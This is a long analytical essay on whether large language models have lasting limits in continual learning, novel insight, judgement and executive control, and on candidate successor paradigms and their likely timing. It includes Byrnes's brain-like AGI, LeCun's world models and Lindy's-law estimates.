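Four months later, OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did much better on both the plain and the disguised block puzzles. After 18 months, eggsyntax wrote that essentially all of the specific evidence that had seemed most compelling no longer held for frontier models. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think later scored above 85% on the original ARC-AGI, which would have won the grand prize if the model had been eligible. Some of the 2024 tests were also unfair, because most people would fail them too. In one disguised version of the block puzzles, an object could "feast" another object, and in another the names were random strings of letters.

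These failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who names a simple puzzle and claims that LLMs will never solve it. They are weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, because none of the puzzles required ideas that build on one another over weeks or months. Shapira objected that everything resembles everything else at some level, since every mathematical proof is a chain of the same few kinds of step. Byrnes answered that he meant complexity built on complexity, with the new ideas only in the model's context and not in its weights. His argument about imitation therefore depends heavily on what a model can learn after training ends.

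### Learning that lasts

Most current models lack continual learning. As *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out, they start each conversation with no memory of the last one unless other software supplies a record. Developers have mostly responded by improving these records, with longer contexts, notes and searchable databases.

Records are enough for many jobs, but the newsletter Understanding AI has pointed out that they may not give an agent the ability to recognise new patterns and form new hunches. One reader added that an agent can do someone's own task only as well as that person's written instructions allow, unless the next model is trained on the task with reinforcement learning. An experienced employee often knows much more than they could put in a handover document.

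Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) makes the same point by distinguishing knowledge from information. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database with the contents of a thousand textbooks and asking him to design a cheaper laser scanner. One entry gives the safe energy for a pulsed laser at a given beam diameter, but the man doesn't know what a laser, a pulse or a beam diameter is. He would need years of study before he could use the database. Byrnes thinks LLMs rarely seem this helpless because training has already given them some understanding of nearly everything people have written down. He thinks LLMs would be just as helpless as the man in a field that nobody has invented yet.

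His argument that LLMs can't acquire this kind of learning through imitation involves two learning algorithms. One is a deep Q network, a type of program that in 2013 learned to play Atari games by trial and error. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward if it takes action a in situation s. After a move, the program changes the network's weights w by a rule that in simplified form is

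w ← w + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)] ∇Q(s, a).

Here r is the reward from the move and s′ is the situation that followed. The maximum is over the actions a′ available next, γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the change. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on r and s′, and ∇Q(s, a) is the direction in which changing the weights raises the estimate fastest. The network starts with random weights and gets better at the game over a million such changes.

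The other algorithm is the one that trains LLMs. Suppose developers record every move the deep Q network makes as it learns, train a transformer to predict each move, then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. To keep improving as the original did, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of the original's repeated weight changes using only temporary activity in its network. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would eventually find the learning algorithm itself, but a transformer can find only the closest approximation that a transformer can compute.

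Byrnes accepts that a transformer can imitate a few changes of this kind, as von Oswald and colleagues found in 2022. But he thinks imitating millions is practically impossible, because later changes build on earlier ones. By his account, an LLM can imitate a student before or after a month of studying category theory, but it can't imitate how the student learns during that month.

The evidence on this narrower claim is thin. Laskin and colleagues reported in 2022 that a transformer trained on records of other programs learning could itself improve with experience. Byrnes is reluctant to accept the result as reported. A commenter who had begun to examine how those transformers worked doubted that they had really learned to learn on such simple tasks, but saw no reason to be sure that a bigger network given harder tasks would also fail.

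Most of the debate under the post concerned a different thought experiment. Byrnes imagines training an LLM from scratch on data that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. The model then gets linear algebra textbooks in its context and has to answer hard questions that the textbooks don't answer. He strongly predicts that it would fail. His reason is that a transformer with L layers can take at most L sequential steps to produce one token, and what the upper layers work out can reach the lower layers only through the token they choose. Someone new to matrices has to understand matrix multiplication before eigenvectors, and Byrnes thinks the whole chain is too long for one pass through the network.

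An LLM can write notes, and T tokens of notes allow up to T × L steps. One commenter argued that this is enough. The model could work out what a matrix is and write an explanation suited to its own way of processing text, so that its lower layers quickly recover the idea whenever they process that passage. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write such explanations and to notice when one has failed. Byrnes replied that the notes are just a longer textbook, which the network still has to understand afresh for every token, whereas a person can understand their notes later because their brain changed while they were taking them.

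The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning teaches it inefficiently, but thought it plausible that models could do it in the near future. Another reader found Byrnes mostly convincing, and wondered how much would change if a model's first layer could use the last layer's output from the previous token.

The disagreement is about whether any text exists from which a network with fixed weights could learn a deep new idea in one pass. Nobody has run the experiment, which would mean removing linear algebra from a model's training data and then testing whether the trained model could learn it from a text. It would be expensive and only partly informative. Removing linear algebra would also remove much of physics, statistics and machine learning, so a model that failed might have done so only because it was a worse model overall. A model that passed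 would seriously weaken Byrnes's argument. A smaller, more isolated field would make a better test, because the experimenters could remove it without harming the rest of the model's training.

The rise in time horizons also bears on this limit. One commenter said that ten years ago the same argument would have persuaded him that a fixed transformer could never do eight hours of expert work, since finding one's way around unfamiliar code involves some learning. Byrnes denies that an LLM has to learn anything new to do this. One standard training collection contains about two billion lines of code, which would take a person a century to read without sleeping, and he thinks anyone who had read it all could do METR's eight-hour tasks by recombining what they already knew. He may be right, but if eight hours of skilled work needs no new learning, then agents without continual learning can do far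 more of the economy's work than most people would have guessed, and the limit is less of an obstacle.

Researchers are also working on methods that do change the weights. One that came up in the discussion is Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana released in February 2026. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to modify a model. Instead of changing a full table of weights W, with d rows and d columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin tables:

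W′ = W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. If d is 4,096 and r is 8, the addition has 65,536 adjustable numbers where the full table has almost 17 million. Normally a developer finds B and A through many steps of training. Sakana trained a second network that takes in a document and produces them immediately, so that the model can use the document without having it in context.

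Byrnes calls such ideas cool but doesn't count them as real continual learning. Moving a manual into the weights saves space in the context window, but it's unclear whether the model can then build on what it absorbed, the way a person who has studied one manual can understand a more advanced one. A more direct method is to let a model work something out in context, train it on the results and repeat. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old abilities.

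Even if Byrnes's argument is entirely correct, it applies only to what imitation can do, and he says explicitly that it doesn't show LLMs can't scale to superintelligence. He says that if developers found a good way to keep updating an LLM's weights, the learning would come from the updating program and not from imitation. The result would still be an LLM-based agent by Herd's definition, though Byrnes expects it would be less friendly than today's models.

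A slower alternative needs no new algorithm. Developers replace their models every few months, and they could train each new model on what a million copies of its predecessor learned at work. Human knowledge accumulates similarly, since each generation teaches the next. But somebody has to decide which lessons are true and worth keeping, and if the old model decides, its mistakes enter the training data along with its discoveries.

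As of late 2026, the gap is still open, and most benchmarks don't measure it, so it is hard to tell how fast it is closing. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley who is designing benchmarks for continual learning, complains that people at AI conferences talk a lot about how smart agents are and little about how much they learn. The result to look for is an agent that improves over hundreds of related tasks, well beyond what a fresh copy with the same notes can do, and then uses what it learned to master something harder.

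### Having new ideas and recognising good ones

In early 2025, Cole Wyeth, a LessWrong writer, claimed that LLMs had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, asked for counterexamples in *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?*. He had heard of a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work until an LLM diagnosed the problem and suggested a fix. The chemist assumed the idea came from the internet but couldn't find it there, even knowing what to look for.

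Demski also had a reason to expect such cases. In one experiment, researchers trained an LLM only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones, and the model could then state that the city was Paris, though no single training example contained that fact. People already knew where Paris was, but a model that can combine scattered evidence this way might also arrive at facts that nobody knows.

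The examples readers offered were all arguable. For example, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used an LLM to write millions of short programs and kept improving the best ones. A few of these programs solved a problem about cap sets, which are sets of grid points with no three on a line. They found a cap set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension. The result was new, but most of the programs were useless, and a separate program picked out the ones that worked.

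In another example, Google's AI co-scientist gave biologists five hypotheses, one of which matched a result they hadn't yet published. It later turned out that the biologists had published a related finding and given it to the system. In a third, LLMs suggested a conjecture to a group of mathematicians and later found a more elegant proof than the group's own, but the mathematicians had to pick that proof out from many wrong ones.

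RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that good scores on difficult exams can settle the matter, since a model may have trained on the questions or guessed the right answer. Open problems avoid the first difficulty because there is no known answer to copy. Wyeth himself said that proving any open conjecture in mathematics would count, provided nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose.

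By that standard, "precisely zero" is now false. AI solved 2 of 68 open problems in the fixed-budget run of the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark. That is a low rate, but people had failed to solve any of them, and there is no figure for how many a team of mathematicians would solve with a comparable budget.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof leaves almost no doubt that the conclusion follows, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the result in the manuscript. OpenAI acknowledges that results without formal proofs could contain errors. Even if many of the manuscripts are wrong, it would be hard to argue that LLMs can't produce new mathematics.

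The remaining sceptical case concerns concepts and judgement. Byrnes told Shapira that an LLM on the verge of a new concept in mathematics might well reach it, just as a person might. But he doubts that it could keep the concept, explore it for months and build further concepts on it. He interprets mathematicians' reports as showing that LLMs, for all their achievements, have not produced useful new ways of thinking about a subject. A long list of proofs doesn't address this doubt. If mathematicians adopted an LLM's definition in their own work, that would count against his view, and a steady supply of such definitions would refute it.

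Judgement, or discernment, is the ability to tell one's good ideas from one's bad ones. Suppose a fraction q of a model's ideas are good, and whoever screens them accepts a good idea with probability s and a bad one with probability f. The share of accepted ideas that are good is then

qs / (qs + (1 − q)f).

If 1% of ideas are good, and the screening accepts 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones, only about one accepted idea in twelve is good. If the screening accepted only 0.1% of bad ideas, 90% of accepted ideas would be good. The proof checker Lean accepts almost no incorrect proofs, so a model with mediocre judgement can succeed in mathematics by making many attempts. In most other fields, the only screening that quick is the opinion of the model itself or of a busy person.

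This would explain why the results outside mathematics are weaker. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, people supplied much of the insight that Anthropic credited to Claude, as in the co-scientist episode.

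Kirgis and colleagues ran a more direct test in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to satisfy on questions they have already answered. But the pattern is the same as when METR had models design new evaluations.

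There is some evidence of progress. According to eggsyntax, later experiments found that LLMs could work out the rules of small invented scientific domains, though only up to a certain complexity and not very reliably. The model has to choose and interpret its own experiments in these domains, so they test judgement more directly than proofs do. The strongest evidence against a lasting limit would come from repeating the study by Kirgis and colleagues with more papers and with judges who don't know which results came from AI, and finding that the judges accept the agents' work about as often as people's.

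Vladimir Nesov's reply to Herd, that agents could keep AI improving by applying established methods, also answers these arguments, because it doesn't require agents to have new ideas. The commenter who argued with Byrnes about linear algebra similarly thought AI research had plenty of easy improvements left that need hardly any new understanding. It seems right that many known methods remain to be applied. Most people do valuable work without ever inventing an important new concept.

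But skilled use of existing concepts also takes judgement. A research engineer who knows every published technique still has to guess which one will help and then recognise whether it did. Kirgis and colleagues' agents fell short at roughly this point. Nesov's reply is therefore much stronger against the claim that LLMs can't invent than against the claim that they can't tell which of their ideas are good.

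### Staying in control of their own thinking

Psychologists usually divide executive function into working memory (holding and manipulating information), inhibition (suppressing automatic responses) and cognitive flexibility (adapting when the rules change). People who are good at one of these tend to be good at the others. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is also true of LLMs.

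The main experiments used six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 7 to 72 billion weights. Each model took standard psychological tests in text form, with 30 variations of prompt wording and layout because LLMs are sensitive to both. In the working memory tests, the models repeated strings of digits forwards and backwards, remembered items while checking sums or judging sentences, and reported whether a letter matched the one a few turns earlier.

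The six models also played the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, which tests flexibility. The player has to work out, from feedback after each card, whether to sort by number, shape or colour, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. To test inhibition, the models took the flanker task, in which the player responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores the letters around it. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), an earlier version of the study, gives their scores on both tests.

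| Test | Models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% |
| Remember items while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Remember items while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| Match the letter three turns back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Card sorting | 27–44% | 70–80% |
| Flanker task, conflicting letters | about 40–60% | 93–96% |

The models' memory was far better than people's on most of the tests, and larger models generally remembered more. But better memory didn't bring better control. In card sorting, the models did little better than a player who picked one of the three rules at random each time, who would be right a third of the time. They often kept using the old rule after it had changed, and their accuracy fell as the game went on. Some prompts in the 2026 study told the models to keep the rule after a correct answer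 and switch to a different one after a mistake, but the models didn't manage to follow this strategy. A player who followed it exactly would make about two errors per rule change and, with 10 to 15 cards to a rule, score between 80% and 87%, which is good enough to match people.

On the flanker task, the models were nearly perfect when the surrounding letters called for the same response as the middle one, but only about 50% accurate when they called for a different response. The models may be failing to ignore distractions, but the earlier paper acknowledges that they may just have trouble identifying the middle of a string.

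These results are weak evidence of a permanent limit. The six models were small or medium-sized, dated from 2024, and answered without reasoning first. De Langis and colleagues also tested two models that reason before answering, but both had only about 8 billion weights. Reasoning helped with the flanker task but not with card sorting, and it was often absurdly long on simple questions. The study doesn't cover any frontier model of 2026. ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra does well, requires some of the same skills as card sorting, but its rules are fixed, so it doesn't test how a model responds when a rule that has been working stops being correct.

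Running the card-sorting test on current models would take an afternoon, and a score near 80% would remove most of this evidence. For a harder test based on real work, an experimenter could give an agent a week-long task, change one requirement on the third day, and count how many later steps still follow the old requirement. If newer generations of models have longer time horizons but make at least as many of these mistakes, weak control would start to look like a lasting limit.

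## If LLMs fall short, what could replace them, and how soon?

People learn on the job, form new concepts and notice when a rule has changed, so some algorithm can do all of this even if LLMs never will. Researchers who doubt LLMs disagree about what that algorithm is like and how close anyone is to finding it. Steven Byrnes has worked out one answer in unusual detail. He expects a kind of AI that needs very little computing power and goes from being obscure to far exceeding human ability within about two years.

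### An AGI that learns like a brain

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, sets a high bar for AGI. His example is a system that writes a business plan, founds a company and builds it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year without human help. He doesn't think LLMs will ever do this, whatever developers add through training or software. People can do it, so he takes the human brain as proof that a better learning algorithm exists.

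Byrnes's argument is mainly about the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and he thinks it starts out random and learns nearly everything it knows. Readers who doubt this can apply the argument to the whole brain. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution made rather few changes between chimpanzees and people. Yet people used the same brain to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but they have built only toy simulations from them.

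Brain-like AGI would learn from reward and planning, rather than by copying people the way an LLM does. In an example from Byrnes, Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, so she says "huh?" and tries to work out what he meant. An LLM trained on Bob's words would instead become more likely to produce them in the same situation. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy invented one, and Byrnes doubts that an LLM trained without any grammatical text would do the same.

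Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to develop as AlphaZero did, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. An AI that imitates people picks up human knowledge quickly, but then has no one better to copy. AlphaZero started with random moves, but once it played like a skilled human, it took little more work to make it play far better than any human. Byrnes likewise expects most of the work on brain-like AGI to come before it can do anything that LLMs can't.

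Byrnes guesses that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from that point to artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. AI 2027, a well-known scenario built around LLMs, puts the same stretch at millions of person-years. In calendar time, Byrnes expects it to take 0 to 2 years, and at the low end a single training run might pass both points in the same week. Companies would then have little time to put a weaker version to use. He tends to say that the new AI will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", which from June 2025 means 2030 to 2050, and he adds that nobody really knows.

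Byrnes also thinks that something like one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a good home computer, would be enough for training. Elsewhere in the essay he estimates that training would need a thousandth of the computing used to train LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22. An H100, a standard data-centre GPU, does about 10^15 operations per second, so ten of them running at full speed would finish in 2 × 10^6 seconds, or 23 days. That roughly fits his guess of a couple of weeks on equipment of this kind. A gaming GPU with a tenth of the speed of an H100 would need more than six years, so training on one card within a year would require cutting the computation by a further factor of about six.

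These sums show that the estimate is fairly self-consistent, but it comes from Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes. One commenter, who agrees with him that the brain's design is better than the transformer, doubts that a GPU or two could run it, because the brain has many long-distance connections and GPUs are much better at arithmetic than at moving data. A chatbot had told the commenter that matching the brain in this respect would take 5,000 GPUs, a figure he had not checked. Even if it's right, 5,000 GPUs is a modest number for an AI company, so the dispute is more about who could build brain-like AGI than about whether it could be built.

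### Would the change be so sudden?

One objection to Byrnes is that somebody would already have found such an algorithm if it existed, given the money at stake. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, but his exceptions include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, which people could have invented years earlier. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might have an elegant proof that nobody has found despite a million-dollar prize. The suitcase is a poor comparison because suitcase design never attracted comparable investment. The Riemann hypothesis is a better one, but it gives no reason to expect someone to find the algorithm within 25 years.

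Byrnes's strongest evidence is still the brain, but another commenter disputed it by arguing that machine learning may already have found most of what the cortex does. Several network designs that differ from the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well as transformers. The commenter takes this as a sign that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. However, all of these networks learn to predict text. If Byrnes is right that imitation sets the limit, they should all run into the same limit regardless of design.

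AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote the most thorough criticism. He thinks that a weaker version of the new paradigm would come first, and that developers would combine it with LLMs. Nearly every approach to AI allows some mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. He suggests that even a brain would probably do better if someone modified its algorithm and trained it with 10^26 operations of imitation learning on the best human data. Developers would get useful results earlier this way, from less capable systems, and the transition would be smoother.

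Byrnes replied that a module in Alice's head that made her repeat whatever Bob said would get in the way of her understanding. Greenblatt answered that LLMs do more than repeat, since training on random code makes them better at many other things, and that engineers only need to find *some* way to use human data. The history of Go partly supports both of them. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and soon beat AlphaGo easily. Imitation didn't produce the best player, but it produced a very strong one earlier, which is enough for Greenblatt's argument.

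A mixture that does no better than LLMs also doesn't count against Byrnes's estimate, because his 0 to 30 person-years begin only when the new AI does something LLMs can't. But as LLMs improve, the new AI must do more to reach that starting point, so it becomes more plausible, and less remarkable, that little work remains after it.

He also can't see what would make the transition gradual. The new AI would have to be impressive yet stay short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Once researchers understood the brain's algorithm in outline, they could get the details from the 100,000 or so papers that neuroscientists have already written.

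One critic answered that there needn't be a single obstacle. Evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm might consist of 20 innovations, each of which makes an AI somewhat smarter. Suppose each takes 50 person-years to find. If an AI needs 19 of them before it can do anything LLMs can't, 50 person-years of work remain at that point, which would take a team of a hundred six months. If it needs only ten, 500 remain, and the same team would take five years. Another commenter objected that people who copy a steam engine part by part may get nothing until the last part is in place. Byrnes's estimate requires almost all of the essential parts to be found before an AI can do anything LLMs can't, and neither argument is enough to tell whether they would be.

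Greenblatt's own candidate for the bottleneck is efficiency. He can imagine early versions that need a thousand times as much computing as a human lifetime to match top experts. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Progress through the human range also costs computing power. If ten times more computing raises ability by r standard deviations of human skill, then raising it by d standard deviations takes

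10^(d/r)

times more computing. From a skilled human, at 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman level at 7.5, d is 5.5. In Go, r was perhaps 2 to 4, and Greenblatt puts the total increase at around 30 to 300 times. For AIs that match top humans at intellectual work he expects r to be about 1.2, and the formula then gives about 38,000. A project that began with ten GPUs would need 380,000 of them to cover this distance in training runs of the same length. The largest AI companies have data centres of roughly that size, so the transition could still be quick, but it would not happen in a basement.

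In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes asked whether researchers who take up a new method soon get close to the best efficiency it allows, or need thousands of person-years to find the improvements. Excluding gains from the transformer itself and from finding the right training settings, he estimates that better learning algorithms have improved LLM training efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small model that costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. He attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (roughly 6x), multiplied by gains from learning algorithms (5x), software that uses the hardware better (2.5x), and better data (8x). An AI that doesn't depend on human data wouldn't need the data improvements, so he thinks researchers would have even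 fewer improvements to find.

This slow progress supports Byrnes if LLM researchers found few improvements because few existed, but it might also mean that improvements are hard to find. At 30% a year, closing a thousandfold gap in efficiency would take 26 years. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training LLMs, doesn't consider the comparison strong evidence either way.

### World models, experience and hybrids

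Other researchers are now trying to build alternatives to LLMs, and some have raised a lot of money. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he said that LLMs are very limited and are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026).

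His company, AMI Labs, works on world models, which Fortune (2025) describes as AI systems that understand physics, keep a persistent memory and plan complex actions. In March 2026, AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* reports that co-founder Michael Rabbat has since told TechCrunch that the company is still researching and building, without giving product plans or dates.

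LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A network called the encoder, f, turns an observation x into a list of numbers that summarises it. A predictor, g, takes this summary and an action a, and predicts the summary of the next observation. Training reduces the error

‖g(f(x_t), a_t) − f(x_{t+1})‖².

In a video of a boat, most of the pixels show waves that nobody could predict. Because the prediction error is measured between summaries rather than pixels, the encoder can leave out the waves and keep the boat's position and heading. To plan, the system tries out actions in the predictor and chooses the ones whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The developers also have to stop the encoder from giving every observation the same summary, because such summaries would be perfectly predictable but contain no information about the observations.

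LeCun, Randall Balestriero and Kerda Varaku also use a boat as the example in a preprint published on 18 November 2026, which Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) describes. An unknown current pushes a boat off course, and the model has to work out where the boat would have ended up if it had steered differently in the same current. They prove that a model trained only on what happened can't determine this by itself, however much data it has. But the observed result contains information about the current. In the simplest case, suppose the model predicts that the boat will end up 10 metres north, and it ends up 10 metres north and 3 metres east. The current has then pushed it 3 metres east, so if the boat had headed west, it would have ended up 7 metres west instead of 10.

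In four physics simulators, using the observed result in this way raised R², the share of the variation the predictions explain, from 38–46% to 86–96%. This helps a system tell a bad decision from bad luck, which any agent needs to do. But the preprint has not been peer reviewed, and results from simulated tasks such as sailing may not carry over to tasks such as founding a company.

LeCun's other recent results are also at an early stage. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes small-scale continual learning in a world model he worked on, which adjusts while planning if, for example, an object weighs less than expected. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports LeCun and Balestriero's claim that a small model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. Tech Times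 reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in May supported the aim of JEPA but also showed that current models remain brittle. So far, he has better evidence that world models can represent simple physical situations than that they can replace LLMs at intellectual work.

David Silver's approach is closer to the one Byrnes fears. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, then left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe his goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, without pre-training or imitation. They work for Sequoia, which invested in the company, so they have reason to be enthusiastic. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe according to Fortune (2026). The UK government's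 Sovereign AI fund also invested (Sovereign AI, 2026).

FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* found no paper, demonstration or benchmark result from the company, whose main computing cluster began running only in June 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects the first public result around February 2028, most likely in games or simulated environments, with an 80% range of February 2027 to June 2030. Its median forecast for a frontier model from Ineffable is June 2035. AlphaZero could play millions of games because the rules of chess and Go fit in a short program, but a superlearner needs a simulated world rich enough to teach it everything else. Silver has revealed little about what his simulations contain.

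Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, doubts that any simulator is rich enough. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. They have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. Sutton says LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence.

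He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which is ordinary neural network training except that it keeps resetting a few of the network's least useful units. Sutton and his colleagues designed it mainly for networks that gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, which is a different problem from losing old abilities. An agent that learned a long series of hard tasks and could still do the early ones would be much better evidence for his claim.

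Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, wants to combine deep learning with symbolic methods, in which a program applies explicit rules to explicit facts. The neural network would recognise things and make guesses, and the symbolic part would reason exactly. AlphaProof already works somewhat like this. It generates proof steps with a neural network and checks them in a formal language. Coding agents that run their own programs are also hybrids of this kind. Marcus can fairly claim these successes for hybrids, but these systems contain an LLM, and many of them are LLM-based agents by Herd's definition. They would count as a replacement only if the symbolic part took over most of what the LLM does now.

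### Estimating the wait from past paradigms

None of these programmes has produced enough to show when it might succeed. In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate the wait from the history of the field using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted n years can be expected to last about n more. The transformer was nine years old, so he expected another advance of that size in nine years. Deep learning, which he dates to 2010, was 16 years old, which suggests a 16-year wait for an advance as large as deep learning.

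A simple formula gives the chance for other periods. Suppose that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between the last advance and the next, and call the whole gap L. The next advance comes within t years if L is no more than n + t, which means that the share of the gap already past, n/L, is at least n/(n + t). That share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the chance is

1 − n/(n + t) = t/(n + t).

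The probability reaches 25% when t is n/3, which is three years for the transformer and a little over five for deep learning. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. The table adds the multilayer perceptron, a simple layered network, which he dates to 1967.

| An advance as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
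|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multilayer perceptron | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The result depends heavily on how big an advance AGI requires. LeCun expects to keep deep learning and replace the LLM, so the transformer row fits his view. Byrnes doesn't think the brain's networks are deep in the same sense as today's, and the successor to LLMs he has in mind may need an advance as big as deep learning or bigger. If the advance has to be as big as the multilayer perceptron, the date when the probability reaches 25% moves from 2029 to the mid-2040s.

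The formula also uses only the latest gap between advances. Alexander's list has neural networks in the 1950s, then the multilayer perceptron, deep learning and the transformer, or about one advance every 20 years. If advances came at random at that rate, the chance of another within three years would be 1 − e^(−3/20), or 14%. Deep learning and the transformer came only seven years apart, and a rate of one every seven years would give 35%. Alexander's 25% lies between the two, so it is a reasonable estimate of the chance of another big advance within three years.

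But the next big advance might not lead to AGI. Sceptics think that deep learning and the transformer were both big advances and that neither was enough. If half of such advances would be enough, the 25% falls to about 12%. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% if LLM progress fizzles out, whereas the formula gives 53% for an advance as big as the transformer. Another saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm in the next five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core algorithm.

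Lindy's law also assumes that people search at a steady rate. Alexander argues that fields attract more researchers as discoveries get harder, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. He adds that AI research is growing unusually fast, so he thinks the wait is probably shorter than Lindy's law suggests. He also expects little delay between invention and use, because most of the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the data centres now exist.

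However, he argues in the same post that the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs still improve with scale. If scaling stops working, he expects them to spend a few months trying every proposal they already have. If he is right, the search is slow now and will speed up greatly if LLMs stall, so when a replacement arrives depends more on when LLMs stall than on the age of the transformer. Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed. One found the idea of all the companies switching to research at once the most persuasive part of the post, while another thought they were already working hard on every available approach. AMI and Ineffable have together raised over $2 billion, so some of the search has begun, but the largest companies spend far more than that on LLMs.

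Alexander is still right on his main point, that someone who is sure LLMs will fall short can't assume AGI is decades away. But 25% is too high a probability for an advance that leads to AGI to come within three years, and something nearer 10% is easier to defend.

### If LLM-based agents find the successor

The search for a replacement could go much faster if LLM-based agents did it. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind treats new paradigms and self-improving AI as separate paths from AGI to superintelligence. Vladimir Nesov's reply to Herd combines the two at an earlier stage, when the agents are not yet AGIs.

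Nesov's agents are reliable but have no original ideas, and they improve AI by known methods. They could make up for their poor learning with brute effort. When they failed at some kind of task, they might write thousands of practice problems, search at length for solutions, keep those that passed a check and train a new model on them. A better learning algorithm would get the same result with far less effort, but the agents only need this method to work until they find that algorithm.

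Learning algorithms suit this kind of search fairly well, because an agent can train a small network and measure how much data it needs to reach a given score. But a new paradigm may score badly for years. Byrnes expects the next one to be obscure and good only for toy demonstrations until shortly before it overtakes everything else. An agent that keeps only what beats the current method would discard such a paradigm, and recognising its promise would take the kind of judgement that agents lack. Nesov's argument therefore works better for a successor that agents can reach through a series of measurable improvements than for the one Byrnes describes.

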